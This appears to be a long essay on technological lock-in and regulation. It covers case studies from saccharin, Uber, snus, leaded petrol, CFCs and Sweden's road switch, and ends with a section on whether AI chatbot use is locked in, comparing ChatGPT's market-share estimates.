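
Nobody disputes that harmless persistence and honest mistakes are common, since every society builds durable things without knowing the future. The disagreement is about avoidable mistakes, and in 1998 Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had documented one in a private market.

Liebowitz and Margolis also gave reasons to expect few such cases. In the earlier example of a market that chose the worse technology without any bad luck, B started £1 behind A but gained three times as much from each adopter. This trap requires such a difference in gains, which they doubt is common, since two rival standards probably benefit from extra users to much the same degree. It also requires that buyers fail to foresee how many others will join, and that nobody who recognises the better technology finds a way to profit from it, for example by buying the rights and subsidising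 the first users.

The famous cases are a poor guide to how often an early lead locks in a worse technology. Economists writing about lock-in keep returning to the keyboard, the video recorder and the Macintosh computer. They picked these examples because the worse technology seemed to have won. Few people write papers about compact discs replacing vinyl records or Windows replacing DOS, although in both cases buyers left an established product for a better one. The list therefore makes harmful lock-in look more common than it is.

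Lists of known cases may also omit the worst losses, because a technology that people abandoned early leaves little evidence of what it might have become. Liebowitz and Margolis tested their opponents' favourite examples, including the keyboard and the video recorder. That is a fair way to answer an argument, but it doesn't measure how often an early lead locks in a worse technology, because showing that those examples are bad is little evidence about the cases nobody has studied.

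Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein's studies come closer to a fair count, because they did not pick their subject on the grounds that something had gone wrong. They looked at how American states wrote their laws on limited liability companies, a type of business whose owners are not personally responsible for its debts. The states' laws became more alike, as one would expect under increasing returns, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. The subject is narrow, and it concerns laws rather than products.

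The definition of an avoidable mistake also helps to keep the number low. If a bad arrangement survives, a sceptic can nearly always say that changing it must have cost more than it was worth, and count it as an honest mistake. With the coal wagons, for example, much of that cost came from regulations that Parliament could have changed. David thinks the category of avoidable mistakes is incoherent. His reply to the critics argues that economists should compare whole histories and not only where they end, which is difficult because it means working out what would otherwise have happened. Puffert seems the most reasonable in arguing that the category is useful for deciding what a government should do now, but that a mistake nobody could have foreseen may still be very expensive.

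Liebowitz and Margolis worry more about lock-in outside markets. An entrepreneur can make money by persuading customers to leave a bad product, but nobody can easily buy out a ruler or a legal system. They point out that people did not choose slavery, or for much of history their governments, through voluntary trade, and that such bad arrangements can last a very long time. They are also less confident about laws that develop from earlier laws, since judges and legislators gain little personally by replacing a poor rule with a better one.

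## Does wide use make a technology harder to regulate?

Liebowitz and Margolis trust markets largely because somebody can make money by persuading people to leave a bad arrangement. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that such rewards are rare in politics. An investor who expects a product to do well in ten years can buy a share of it today. A politician who faces an election in two years takes the blame for a reform now, and a successor gets the credit. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension. Stockman had little interest in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

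Pierson gives several reasons why early steps in politics tend to reinforce themselves. People join a party or a campaign when they expect others to join, and organisations are harder to start than to keep going. Of 40 large American associations that began before 1900, 19 had more than 1% of the population as members for at least fifty years. Laws bind everybody, so people learn skills and make plans that suit the existing laws. Officials can use their power to write rules that help them keep it. It is also hard to tell which policy caused which result, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Legislators often deliberately make their laws hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to hold office later.

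Governments do have one advantage over markets in that they can order everyone to switch at once. The two hospitals from the earlier example each waited for the other to move, but a health ministry could have set a date for both. Pierson cites Britain's change to metric units, though he considers it a modest example because the change was only a small burden for each person.

Pierson's argument about institutions is also relevant to products. Once many people use a product, its users, its investors and the businesses that depend on it can put pressure on any later rules, an effect called adoption momentum. Users and firms may campaign for the product. Legislators may exempt products already on sale from a new law. Regulators may have to prove that an established product is harmful, whereas the seller of a new one would have had to prove it safe. A company may also deliberately grow fast so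 that a ban would anger too many people.

Resistance to change should protect strict rules as well as permissive ones. If a government bans a product before many people use it, the ban should also be hard to reverse.

### Two sweeteners

In October 1969 the US government banned cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, from general use in food because it appeared to cause cancer in laboratory animals. In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. The Delaney clause, part of a 1958 law, barred the FDA from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Americans still can't buy food sweetened with cyclamate, but saccharin has remained on sale throughout.

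In the doctoral thesis *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners*, Cummings (1984) attributes much of the difference to substitutes. In 1969 the makers of diet drinks could replace cyclamate with saccharin. Coca-Cola had a new recipe for its diet drink Fresca in production within two days, and Pepsi advertised that its diet cola could do without cyclamate. Abbott Laboratories, the main manufacturer of cyclamate, found few allies. In a survey, 87% of people said they were grateful to the government for protecting them. The tobacco company Philip Morris paid for the research, though Cummings reports that it did not try to influence the work.

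By 1977 saccharin users had no other artificial sweetener to turn to, and the FDA did not approve the next one, aspartame, until 1981. Between 50 and 70 million Americans used saccharin regularly. The Calorie Control Council, which represented the diet-food industry, spent close to $1 million in less than a month on a campaign that included newspaper advertisements urging readers to write to Congress. Diabetes charities testified against the ban and organised their own letters. Only 16% of people now felt grateful, and 69% thought the government was exaggerating the danger, compared with 18% for cyclamate. According to Time, saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and phone calls to some congressional offices in one week.

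The FDA retreated in April, offering to let people buy saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food and drink, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. Congress went further and in early November passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which stopped the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin on the basis of any existing study. Congress also required a warning label and ordered research on saccharin's risks and benefits. It renewed the moratorium repeatedly, and the FDA formally dropped its proposal in 1991.

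By Cummings's figures, the average American consumed slightly less artificial sweetener in 1977 than before the cyclamate ban, enough to replace 6.6 pounds of sugar compared with 7.2 pounds in 1968. But cyclamate supplied only 2.2 of the 7.2 pounds, while saccharin supplied all of the 6.6. Wide use seems to have mattered here mainly because saccharin users had no other artificial sweetener to switch to.

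Canada fits this explanation fairly well. It announced its own saccharin ban on the same day as the FDA, on the same evidence, while cyclamate was still legal there. It went ahead and removed saccharin from soft drinks, though pharmacies could still sell it. But Canada may also have had fewer users to object, since four-fifths of the world's diet soft drink sales in the early 1980s were in the United States.

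At the time, Cummings considered the evidence against saccharin stronger than the evidence against cyclamate, which counts against the simpler explanation that Congress noticed the saccharin evidence was weak. Scientists changed their minds later. OEHHA, California's agency for assessing environmental health hazards, records that in 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that saccharin gave rats tumours through a mechanism that does not apply to humans, because rat urine is so different. In 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of likely carcinogens, as the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens* reported, and Congress ended the warning labels.

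The public protest therefore protected a product that was probably safe. But the protesters could not have known that in 1977, and they would presumably have written the same letters if saccharin had been dangerous. Worryingly, the pressure on Congress depended on how much people wanted saccharin, and only loosely on how much harm it did.

### Chemicals that were there first

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could control dangerous industrial chemicals. The EPA was to examine new chemicals before companies began producing them for sale. More than 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and Congress allowed them to stay. Bergeson and Engler (2026) point out in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that the law did not require the EPA to examine these existing chemicals.

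To restrict one of these chemicals, the EPA had to prove that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a standard that courts made almost impossible to meet, according to PolicyRisk's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. Even for asbestos, which was well known to cause cancer, a court overturned most of the EPA's ban in 1991. Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* counts only one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical in the law's first forty years. The law also gave old chemicals an advantage over new ones, because a company with a safer replacement had to submit it for review while its competitors could keep selling the original.

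The exemption had a practical reason as well as a political one. Nobody could have tested 62,000 chemicals at once, and stopping their sale until they were tested would have closed much of American industry. But the backlog existed only because companies had started selling the chemicals before anyone had to check them. If Congress had passed the same law in 1926, far fewer chemicals would have needed an exemption.

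The exemption lasted forty years, until Congress reformed the law in June 2016. According to the EPA, the reform required it to evaluate existing chemicals by enforceable deadlines. The reform is named after Frank Lautenberg, a senator who had introduced such bills in five successive Congresses and died before one passed.

The EPA has made slow progress since then. EPA (2022) admitted to Congress that it had completed only one of its first ten evaluations on time. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning. Wide use can't be the only cause of the delays, since new chemicals have no users to defend them. The workload is also very large. In 2019 the GAO put the number of chemicals in active use at more than 40,000. Even at a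 hundred evaluations a year, far more than the EPA has managed so far, reviewing them all would take more than 400 years, though many probably need little scrutiny.

### Who has to prove what

The side that has to prove its case is likely to lose when the evidence is unclear. After the cyclamate ban, Abbott sent the FDA more than 300 toxicology reports. In 1980 the FDA refused to allow cyclamate back on the market because the company had not shown it was safe, although Cummings thought later studies had almost cleared it. Saccharin stayed on sale throughout, under the same law and with more damaging evidence against it. The manufacturer formally had to prove safety in both cases, but in practice inconclusive evidence is a problem only for a seller whose product is not already on the market.

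The US government tried to put the burden on e-cigarette sellers after the product had arrived. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco. The maker of a new tobacco product must now apply for permission, and the FDA may grant it only if sales would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking account of non-users as well as users. Products on the market on 15 February 2007 are exempt, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*, so a cigarette brand from 2006 needs no permission. E-cigarettes have been on sale in the United States since 2007, according to Financial Radars' *FDA Announces Big Shift on Fruit-Flavored E-Cigarettes*. They generally need permission, although they are probably much less harmful than smoking.

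The FDA did not extend these rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, and then it let companies keep selling existing products while they prepared their applications. After postponements and a lawsuit, the deadline fell in September 2020. Sellers did have to prove their case, but by then Americans had been vaping for thirteen years. A slow review keeps a new product off the market but leaves an existing one on sale, so the burden of official delay shifts from the company to the public.

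The burden of proof still had some effect once the FDA applied it. Vaping among teenagers surged in 2019. The first Trump administration restricted some flavours and raised the age for buying tobacco to 21, and under President Biden the FDA rejected more than a million applications for sweet and fruity products, as Good Morning America reported. Use among young people fell to 5.9% in 2024 and 5.2% in 2025, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Cancer Advocates Urge Lawmakers to Reduce the Toll of Tobacco*. E-cigarettes had millions of adult users and a large industry by then, but neither prevented the crackdown.

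They had more success later. As a candidate, Donald Trump promised to "save" vaping and won the support of e-cigarette companies, shop owners and enthusiasts. On 5 May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, in mango and blueberry. The same month it issued guidance allowing certain flavoured e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches to stay in shops during its review, which the American Lung Association called a big change of approach.

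The FDA's authorisation of new fruit-flavoured vapes may be a victory for a constituency of vapers, but the agency also had health reasons. The new flavours work only when connected to the phone of a user who has proved their age with a government identity document, the Associated Press (2026) reported. When the FDA authorised another brand, JUUL2, it cited data showing that many smokers had switched completely from cigarettes to the product, and that more had done so with menthol than with tobacco flavour, according to CStore Decisions' *FDA Authorizes Three New Vape Products*. An official with no interest in votes might have approved both. The guidance is better evidence of momentum, because it protects products that the FDA has not finished reviewing.

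### Growing too big to ban

Some companies, unlike saccharin's manufacturers, set out to win a political fight. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) gives that name to any business whose plan depends on changing the law. Its main example is Uber, which connects passengers with drivers through a phone app. Most large American cities regulated taxis heavily, often limiting the number of licences, and Uber tended to start operating first and argue about the rules afterwards. In San Francisco, its first city, it reportedly ignored an order to stop.

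The plan depends on speed. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that Airbnb could establish itself around the world before its opponents could get a law proposed, passed and enforced. By then voters would be on its side. Low prices also help. Uber once cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to its drivers. Klemperer described how firms in markets with network effects often sell cheaply at first to gain users, but Uber's new passengers were also people who would complain if a politician took the service away.

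When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users there the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to him within days. The state's transport secretary told the department, within 48 hours of Uber hiring lobbyists, to leave the company's drivers alone. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to limit the growth of Uber's fleet in New York. Uber added a button to its app that showed passengers a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the proposal.

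Barry and Pollman think rallying users against regulation works best for companies that can add users quickly, can contact them easily, and appeal to a wide range of people, including rich ones. Saccharin's defenders had to buy newspaper space to reach their supporters, while Uber could send a message to every passenger's phone.

Uber also had money and professional lobbyists, which might have been enough without the passengers. Other cases in the same article suggest that money is not always enough. ResponsibleOhio spent more than $20 million on a 2015 ballot campaign to legalise marijuana and lost. It had no customers to call on, although voters may also have disliked its plan to reserve growing rights for its backers. The same month, Airbnb spent $8.4 million against a San Francisco proposal to restrict short-term rentals, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Airbnb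 won by ten points. Car dealers and their employees gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates in the American elections of 2011–12, while Tesla gave $500, but Tesla was slowly winning the right to sell directly to drivers.

The pressure that Uber's passengers exerted is harder to separate from the benefit they got. They wrote to city hall because they liked the service, and that might have persuaded an official to keep Uber even without the emails. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) goes further and argues that this sort of lawbreaking is an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback. This is partly right, because a law that protects taxi owners from competition can persist for decades if nobody has experienced the alternative. But Pollman and Barry (2017) caution that companies like Uber will generally use their political power for their own benefit, which may not be the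 public's. Passengers also know much more about fares and waiting times than about traffic or what drivers earn after paying for their cars.

### Cities that acted early and late

If wide use makes a technology harder to regulate, governments that restricted ride-hailing early should have had an easier time than those that waited. France and London fit this pattern. France outlawed UberPop, which used drivers without professional licences, in the year it launched. Uber defied the law and paid its drivers' fines, but suspended the service in July 2015 after police detained two of its executives. In London, Uber had operated for five years and had about 3.5 million users when the transport authority refused to renew its licence in September 2017. More than 800,000 people signed a petition against the decision, and Uber kept running during its appeal and won a new licence the next year.

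Austin and New York don't fit this pattern so well. Austin, Texas, acted early. In May 2016 its voters kept a rule that drivers must give fingerprints, and Uber and its rival Lyft left the city, but a year later the state legislature overruled Austin and both companies returned. New York gave way in 2015 but froze new licences for ride-hailing cars in August 2018, when Uber was far bigger. By then the council had learned from a study for the city that most drivers earned less than a proposed minimum, and several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves.

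These places differ in their taxis, courts and public transport, so comparing France with London gives little evidence about the effect of timing alone. New York is more useful because the same city tried twice, and the later attempt succeeded. Better evidence of harm apparently outweighed three more years of growth. But the council only limited the number of cars, and by 2018 hardly anybody was proposing to ban Uber. Wide use may do more to prevent a ban than to prevent milder restrictions.

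### The same tobacco on two sides of a border

Snus is a moist tobacco that people place under the lip. The European Union banned its sale in 1992. When Sweden joined in 1995, it got an exemption because snus was traditionally used there, according to the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-151/17* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018). Finland and Austria joined on the same day without an exemption. About a fifth of Swedes use snus every day, according to a pro-snus campaign group cited in Tobacco Reporter's *Snus benefits questioned* (2018).

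This comparison controls for more than the others because the product and the research on its health effects are the same on both sides of the border. Legislators exempted Sweden because many Swedes already used snus, and they said so openly.

The Swedish case does not quite isolate the effect of the number of users. Sweden was negotiating to join the EU, and its voters approved membership by only 52% to 47%, so the other governments had a special reason to make concessions. Sweden also had a large manufacturer, Swedish Match, with jobs and profits at stake. A country that was already a member in 1992, with just as many users but no manufacturer, might have had to accept the ban.

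Snus may also have been good for Swedes, if they used it instead of cigarettes. According to the campaign group, 5% of people in Sweden smoke daily, compared with 24% across the EU. In Norway, which is outside the EU and also allows snus, smoking halved in ten years to 11% while snus use reached 12%. These figures do not show that snus reduced smoking, since both countries also discouraged smoking in other ways. The possible health benefit also doesn't explain why the EU treats Sweden differently, because if snus helps smokers quit in Sweden, it should help them in Denmark too.

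Swedish Match has twice challenged the EU's ban on snus in court and lost. In 2004 the judges upheld the ban, citing the risk that young people would become addicted to nicotine (The Local, *EU upholds ban on Swedish snus*, 2004). They also accepted that legislators could treat snus more strictly than chewing tobacco because snus was new to the markets of the member states. The company sued again, arguing that newer research had shown snus to be less harmful than cigarettes (Reuters, *EU court stands by ban on Swedish tobacco product 'snus'*). On 22 November 2018 the court upheld the ban again, finding it neither discriminatory nor disproportionate (Delhomme, *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld*).

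So the EU's early ban on snus has proved about as durable as the early habit. Few people in most of the EU use snus, so few demand it, while cigarettes, which kill far more people, are legal in every member state. A regulator who acts before a product spreads may find the decision easy to make and keep, but a mistaken ban can last as long as a mistaken decision to allow a product.

### The cases that people forget

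Saccharin and Uber are famous partly because the public fought for them and won. Barry and Pollman's article also mentions companies that lost. Aereo, which sent broadcast television over the internet, went bankrupt in 2014 after the Supreme Court ruled against it. It may have failed because it had not had time to grow too big to ban. But Napster, a music-sharing service, had tens of millions of users and still failed after a court ordered it to stop infringing copyright. Napster had the rapid growth, easy contact with users and mass appeal that Barry and Pollman recommend. However, its opponents in the record industry were rich, and it had to persuade judges, who don't depend on music fans' votes as a mayor does.

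Governments have also banned products that nearly everybody used, such as leaded petrol. People who write about political resistance give these cases less attention because there was less resistance or it failed.

A fairer test would start with every product that a regulator tried to restrict, record how many people used it at the time, and see which restrictions survived. Cummings offers a start, reporting that the FDA tried to ban nineteen food chemicals between 1950 and 1980. Most of them are now obscure. Cummings calls saccharin exceptional among additives because so many people used it and manufacturers had no substitute, whereas they could usually swap one colouring or preservative for another without customers noticing.

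## Can a widely used technology be withdrawn or replaced?

By the 1970s almost all petrol produced worldwide contained lead, and today no country sells leaded petrol for ordinary cars. Governments can evidently withdraw a technology that nearly everybody uses, but in this case it took them most of a century.

### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1922 because it improved engine performance, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The manufacturer stopped selling it in May 1925 while an expert committee investigated for the US Surgeon General. The committee examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended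 longer studies. Sales resumed in 1926. Lead does much of its damage slowly, at doses too small to cause obvious illness, so a few months of examining adults was unlikely to reveal it.

Smog was a large part of the reason the United States eventually turned against lead. Most new American cars from the 1975 model year had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the converters, so filling stations had to stock unleaded petrol. The EPA then cut the permitted amount of lead in stages, and sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles ended in 1996, 72 years after the refinery deaths. Drivers lost very little, because refiners could get similar performance in other ways.

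Other countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. When UNEP and its partners began a campaign against it in 2002, 117 countries still used it. The campaign helped to pay for refinery upgrades and had to overcome resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, ran out in July 2021.

UNEP cites estimates that the ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. These figures compare the present with a world that never gave it up, so the toll from continued use in the last few countries to ban it was much smaller. UNEP also has an interest in reporting a large number. But even a tenth of the estimated annual deaths would add up to more than a million over a decade.

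### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Governments acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, since other propellants were available, but still allowed CFCs in refrigerators. In the mid-1980s companies made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC use by the end of the century.

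Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. The protocol allowed for this uncertainty by providing for regular reviews, and as the evidence grew, governments tightened the target to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Rich countries have paid several billion dollars to help poorer ones switch to alternatives.

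A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, dropped the work around 1980 when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it as a treaty became more likely. So the substitutes were ready partly because companies expected a ban. DuPont could also hope to sell them at a higher price. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

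### Moving everyone at once

Households can replace their refrigerators independently, but railways and drivers depend on matching each other, so many of them have to change standards together.

In the early 1880s nearly 70% of the track in the American South was five feet wide, while almost all other American track used Stephenson's gauge or one close enough to share trains with it. At the border, workers lifted each wagon with a steam hoist and swapped its wheels. According to Gross (2019), *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, no railway was keen to convert alone, because a line at the edge of the region would only have moved the break from one end of its track to the other, and a line in the middle would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

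The southern railways could already make joint decisions through the cartel they ran to keep prices up. In July 1885 its members agreed to convert within a year. On 31 May 1886 they stopped their trains, and over 36 hours workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. Gross estimates the total cost at $1.2 million or more, about $90 a mile. One railway spent about 1.6 times as much on the conversion as the breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

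Gross suggests that without a cartel or mergers, the conversion might not have happened when it did or on the same scale. But two large lines between the Midwest and the South had already converted on their own in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors to convert, so the southern gauge would probably have disappeared eventually. The cartel did not lower its prices after the conversion, so the coordination came at some cost to customers.

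Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967. Its neighbours drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat by the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, an account by Baldwin, an American highway official, reports that parliament had first considered a bill about forty years earlier. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters wanted to stay on the left. Parliament voted for the change anyway in 1963, by almost six to one.

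Waiting made Sweden's switch to right-hand driving far more expensive. Officials estimated the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and more than 600 million, about $120 million, by 1967. Inflation accounts for only a small part of that rise. More than half of the final sum was spent on vehicles, mainly buses, whose doors were on the wrong side. The government recovered nearly all of the total through a special tax on vehicles. Traffic stopped for only five hours in most of the country. Nearly two months later, 57% of Swedes approved of the change and 20% opposed it.

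Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimates that Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%, and that switching earlier would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. Popular Science reports that road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967 and then slowly rose again, though deaths per car kept falling. These raw figures are harder to interpret, partly because Sweden also lowered its speed limits on the day of the change. To address this, Roesel used European countries whose accident records matched Sweden's after 1967 to estimate what Sweden's earlier record would have been if it had driven on the right. The estimate depends on those countries having been a good match before 1967 as well.

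### From MySpace to Facebook

Users moved from MySpace to Facebook without anyone coordinating the switch. In June 2006 the social network MySpace was the most visited website in the United States, ahead of Google. Its American audience peaked at 76.3 million monthly visitors in October 2008 and had more than halved by May 2011, when Facebook had 157 million, according to the Taipei Times (2011). News Corp, which had bought MySpace for $580 million in 2005, sold it for $35 million in June 2011 (Los Angeles Times, *News Corp. sells Myspace for $35 million*).

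MySpace had a network effect in its favor, but joining Facebook was free and took a few minutes, so people could have accounts on both sites, much as households kept a video recorder beside a new DVD player. Ribeiro and Faloutsos (2014), in *Modeling Website Popularity Competition in the Attention-Activity Marketplace*, found that Facebook grew for some time without reducing daily use of MySpace. In July 2008 Facebook introduced a new design that pushed friends' posts to its users, and at about the same time MySpace and three smaller networks began losing daily users. Ribeiro and Faloutsos think that people who spent more time on Facebook posted less on MySpace, so other MySpace users had less to read and gradually left too.

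Their mathematical model predicted the later decline well, but they designed it with this episode in mind. The Los Angeles Times blames poor management and slow innovation, which may also have mattered. Either way, MySpace lost a large lead within three years, and users did not have to agree on a date to leave. But they did not give up social networks, and Facebook soon had far more users than MySpace ever did, so the episode is no evidence that a government could have taken social networks away.

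### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia has been trying to take social media away from children. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Before the law, 96% of Australians aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to a government-commissioned study cited in *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Companies that broke the law initially faced fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty.

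The companies closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Surveys show a much smaller effect on children. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives earlier eSafety figures that show a larger fall, from 49.7% to 31.3%.

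Children can also watch videos without an account. The share using social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. A separate study of 408 adolescents, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found a fairly similar result, with more than 85% of those under 16 still using restricted platforms after three months.

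Most of the children who kept an account did not have to trick an age check. Half told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. The companies lose users by complying, and a child's account can look much like an adult's. Enforcement may be improving. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed 1,536,000 accounts by December 2026. About half of those removals came after July, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*, which also reports that parliament has doubled the maximum fine. The surveys ended in April, so they may understate the law's current effect. The law faces a challenge in Australia's highest court.

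Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing after three months, which is unsurprising because so few had stopped using the platforms. Even if the law works, the benefits may be modest. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviews have found only small links between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

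There are some signs that the network's pull has weakened. The share of children who said that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. But Australia's ban has not moved everybody at once, and ignoring it doesn't carry the immediate danger that driving on the left did in Sweden on 4 September 1967, the day after the country switched to the right. A 14-year-old who keeps an Instagram account still finds friends there, so the ban needs constant enforcement, at least until most of those friends have left.

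### What makes withdrawal possible

In the successful cases, people could still drive, refrigerate food and send freight by rail after the change, because a substitute did the same job. Saccharin's users had no such substitute, and they fought the ban. For the same reason, withdrawing one AI model while similar ones stay on sale should be much easier than withdrawing them all.

Withdrawing a technology is also easier when the government has only a few companies to deal with. British coal wagons lasted so long partly because collieries and many other firms owned them, whereas a handful of producers could end most of the world's CFC output. But small numbers are not enough if the companies would rather not comply, as with the ten platforms covered by Australia's law. DuPont had less reason to resist ending CFC production because it had other products to sell.

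Visible harm seems to affect how quickly a technology is withdrawn more than whether it is withdrawn. Newspapers around the world printed satellite images of the ozone hole, while no parent could see the few points of IQ that a child lost to leaded exhaust fumes. Withdrawal also requires an authority that can bind everyone whose cooperation is needed. Sweden's parliament could decide which side of the road people drove on, and the railways' cartel could set the gauge of most southern track. Nobody had that power over petrol worldwide, so campaigners had to persuade one country after another. The Montreal Protocol came closest to creating such an authority where none existed.

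These conditions come mostly from successful cases, and reasons for success are easy to find afterwards. Not all the conditions are necessary, since MySpace's users left without any authority making them move.

### Reversible, but perhaps not in time

A technology that can be withdrawn may still do most of its damage first. Children who lost IQ points from breathing lead did not regain them when countries stopped using leaded petrol. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to take until the 2060s to return to its 1980 condition, even though rich countries stopped most CFC production in the 1990s.

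Whether a reversal comes in time depends on how fast the harm grows compared with how long people take to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. When NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, early enough to prevent that. With a delay of 72 years, as with American leaded petrol, the treaty would have come in 2046.

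## Is the use of AI already locked in?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google announced in August that a billion people a month were using its Gemini app, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports. The two figures are hard to compare, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total out of four.

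Widespread use of ChatGPT doesn't prove lock-in. Its users may be ready to leave it, or they may depend on chatbots in general without much minding which one they use.

### ChatGPT's lead

ChatGPT is well ahead of its rivals, but estimates of its market share range from under half to over four-fifths. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits through web browsers fell from 71.8% to 56.4% in eleven months (Infobae, *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados*, 2026). The marketing agency Graphite also counts visits through mobile apps, where most people use chatbots, and puts ChatGPT's share at 81.4% (*ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*, 2026). Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, counts people instead of visits and puts the share at 46.4% (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*, 2026).

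| What the firm counts, worldwide | ChatGPT earlier | ChatGPT latest | Gemini latest | Claude latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser visits | 71.8% (October 2025) | 56.4% (September 2026) | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Browser and mobile app visits to six assistants | nearly 90% (September 2025) | 81.4% (July–September 2026) | 5% | 6.8% |
| People using each assistant | over 50% (until January 2026) | 46.4% (end of May 2026) | 27.7% | 10.3% |

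The "nearly 90%" figure follows from growth rates in Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026). Visits to the six assistants rose by 37% in a year and visits to ChatGPT by 24%, so ChatGPT's share of visits must have fallen by about a tenth.

Counting visits favours the assistants people open most often, while counting people treats someone who tried Gemini once the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. All three measures also miss a lot of use, such as Claude running inside a company's own software. All three show that ChatGPT leads and that its share is falling. Its browser visits rose slightly between January and September 2026, so it has not been losing users, but its rivals have grown faster.

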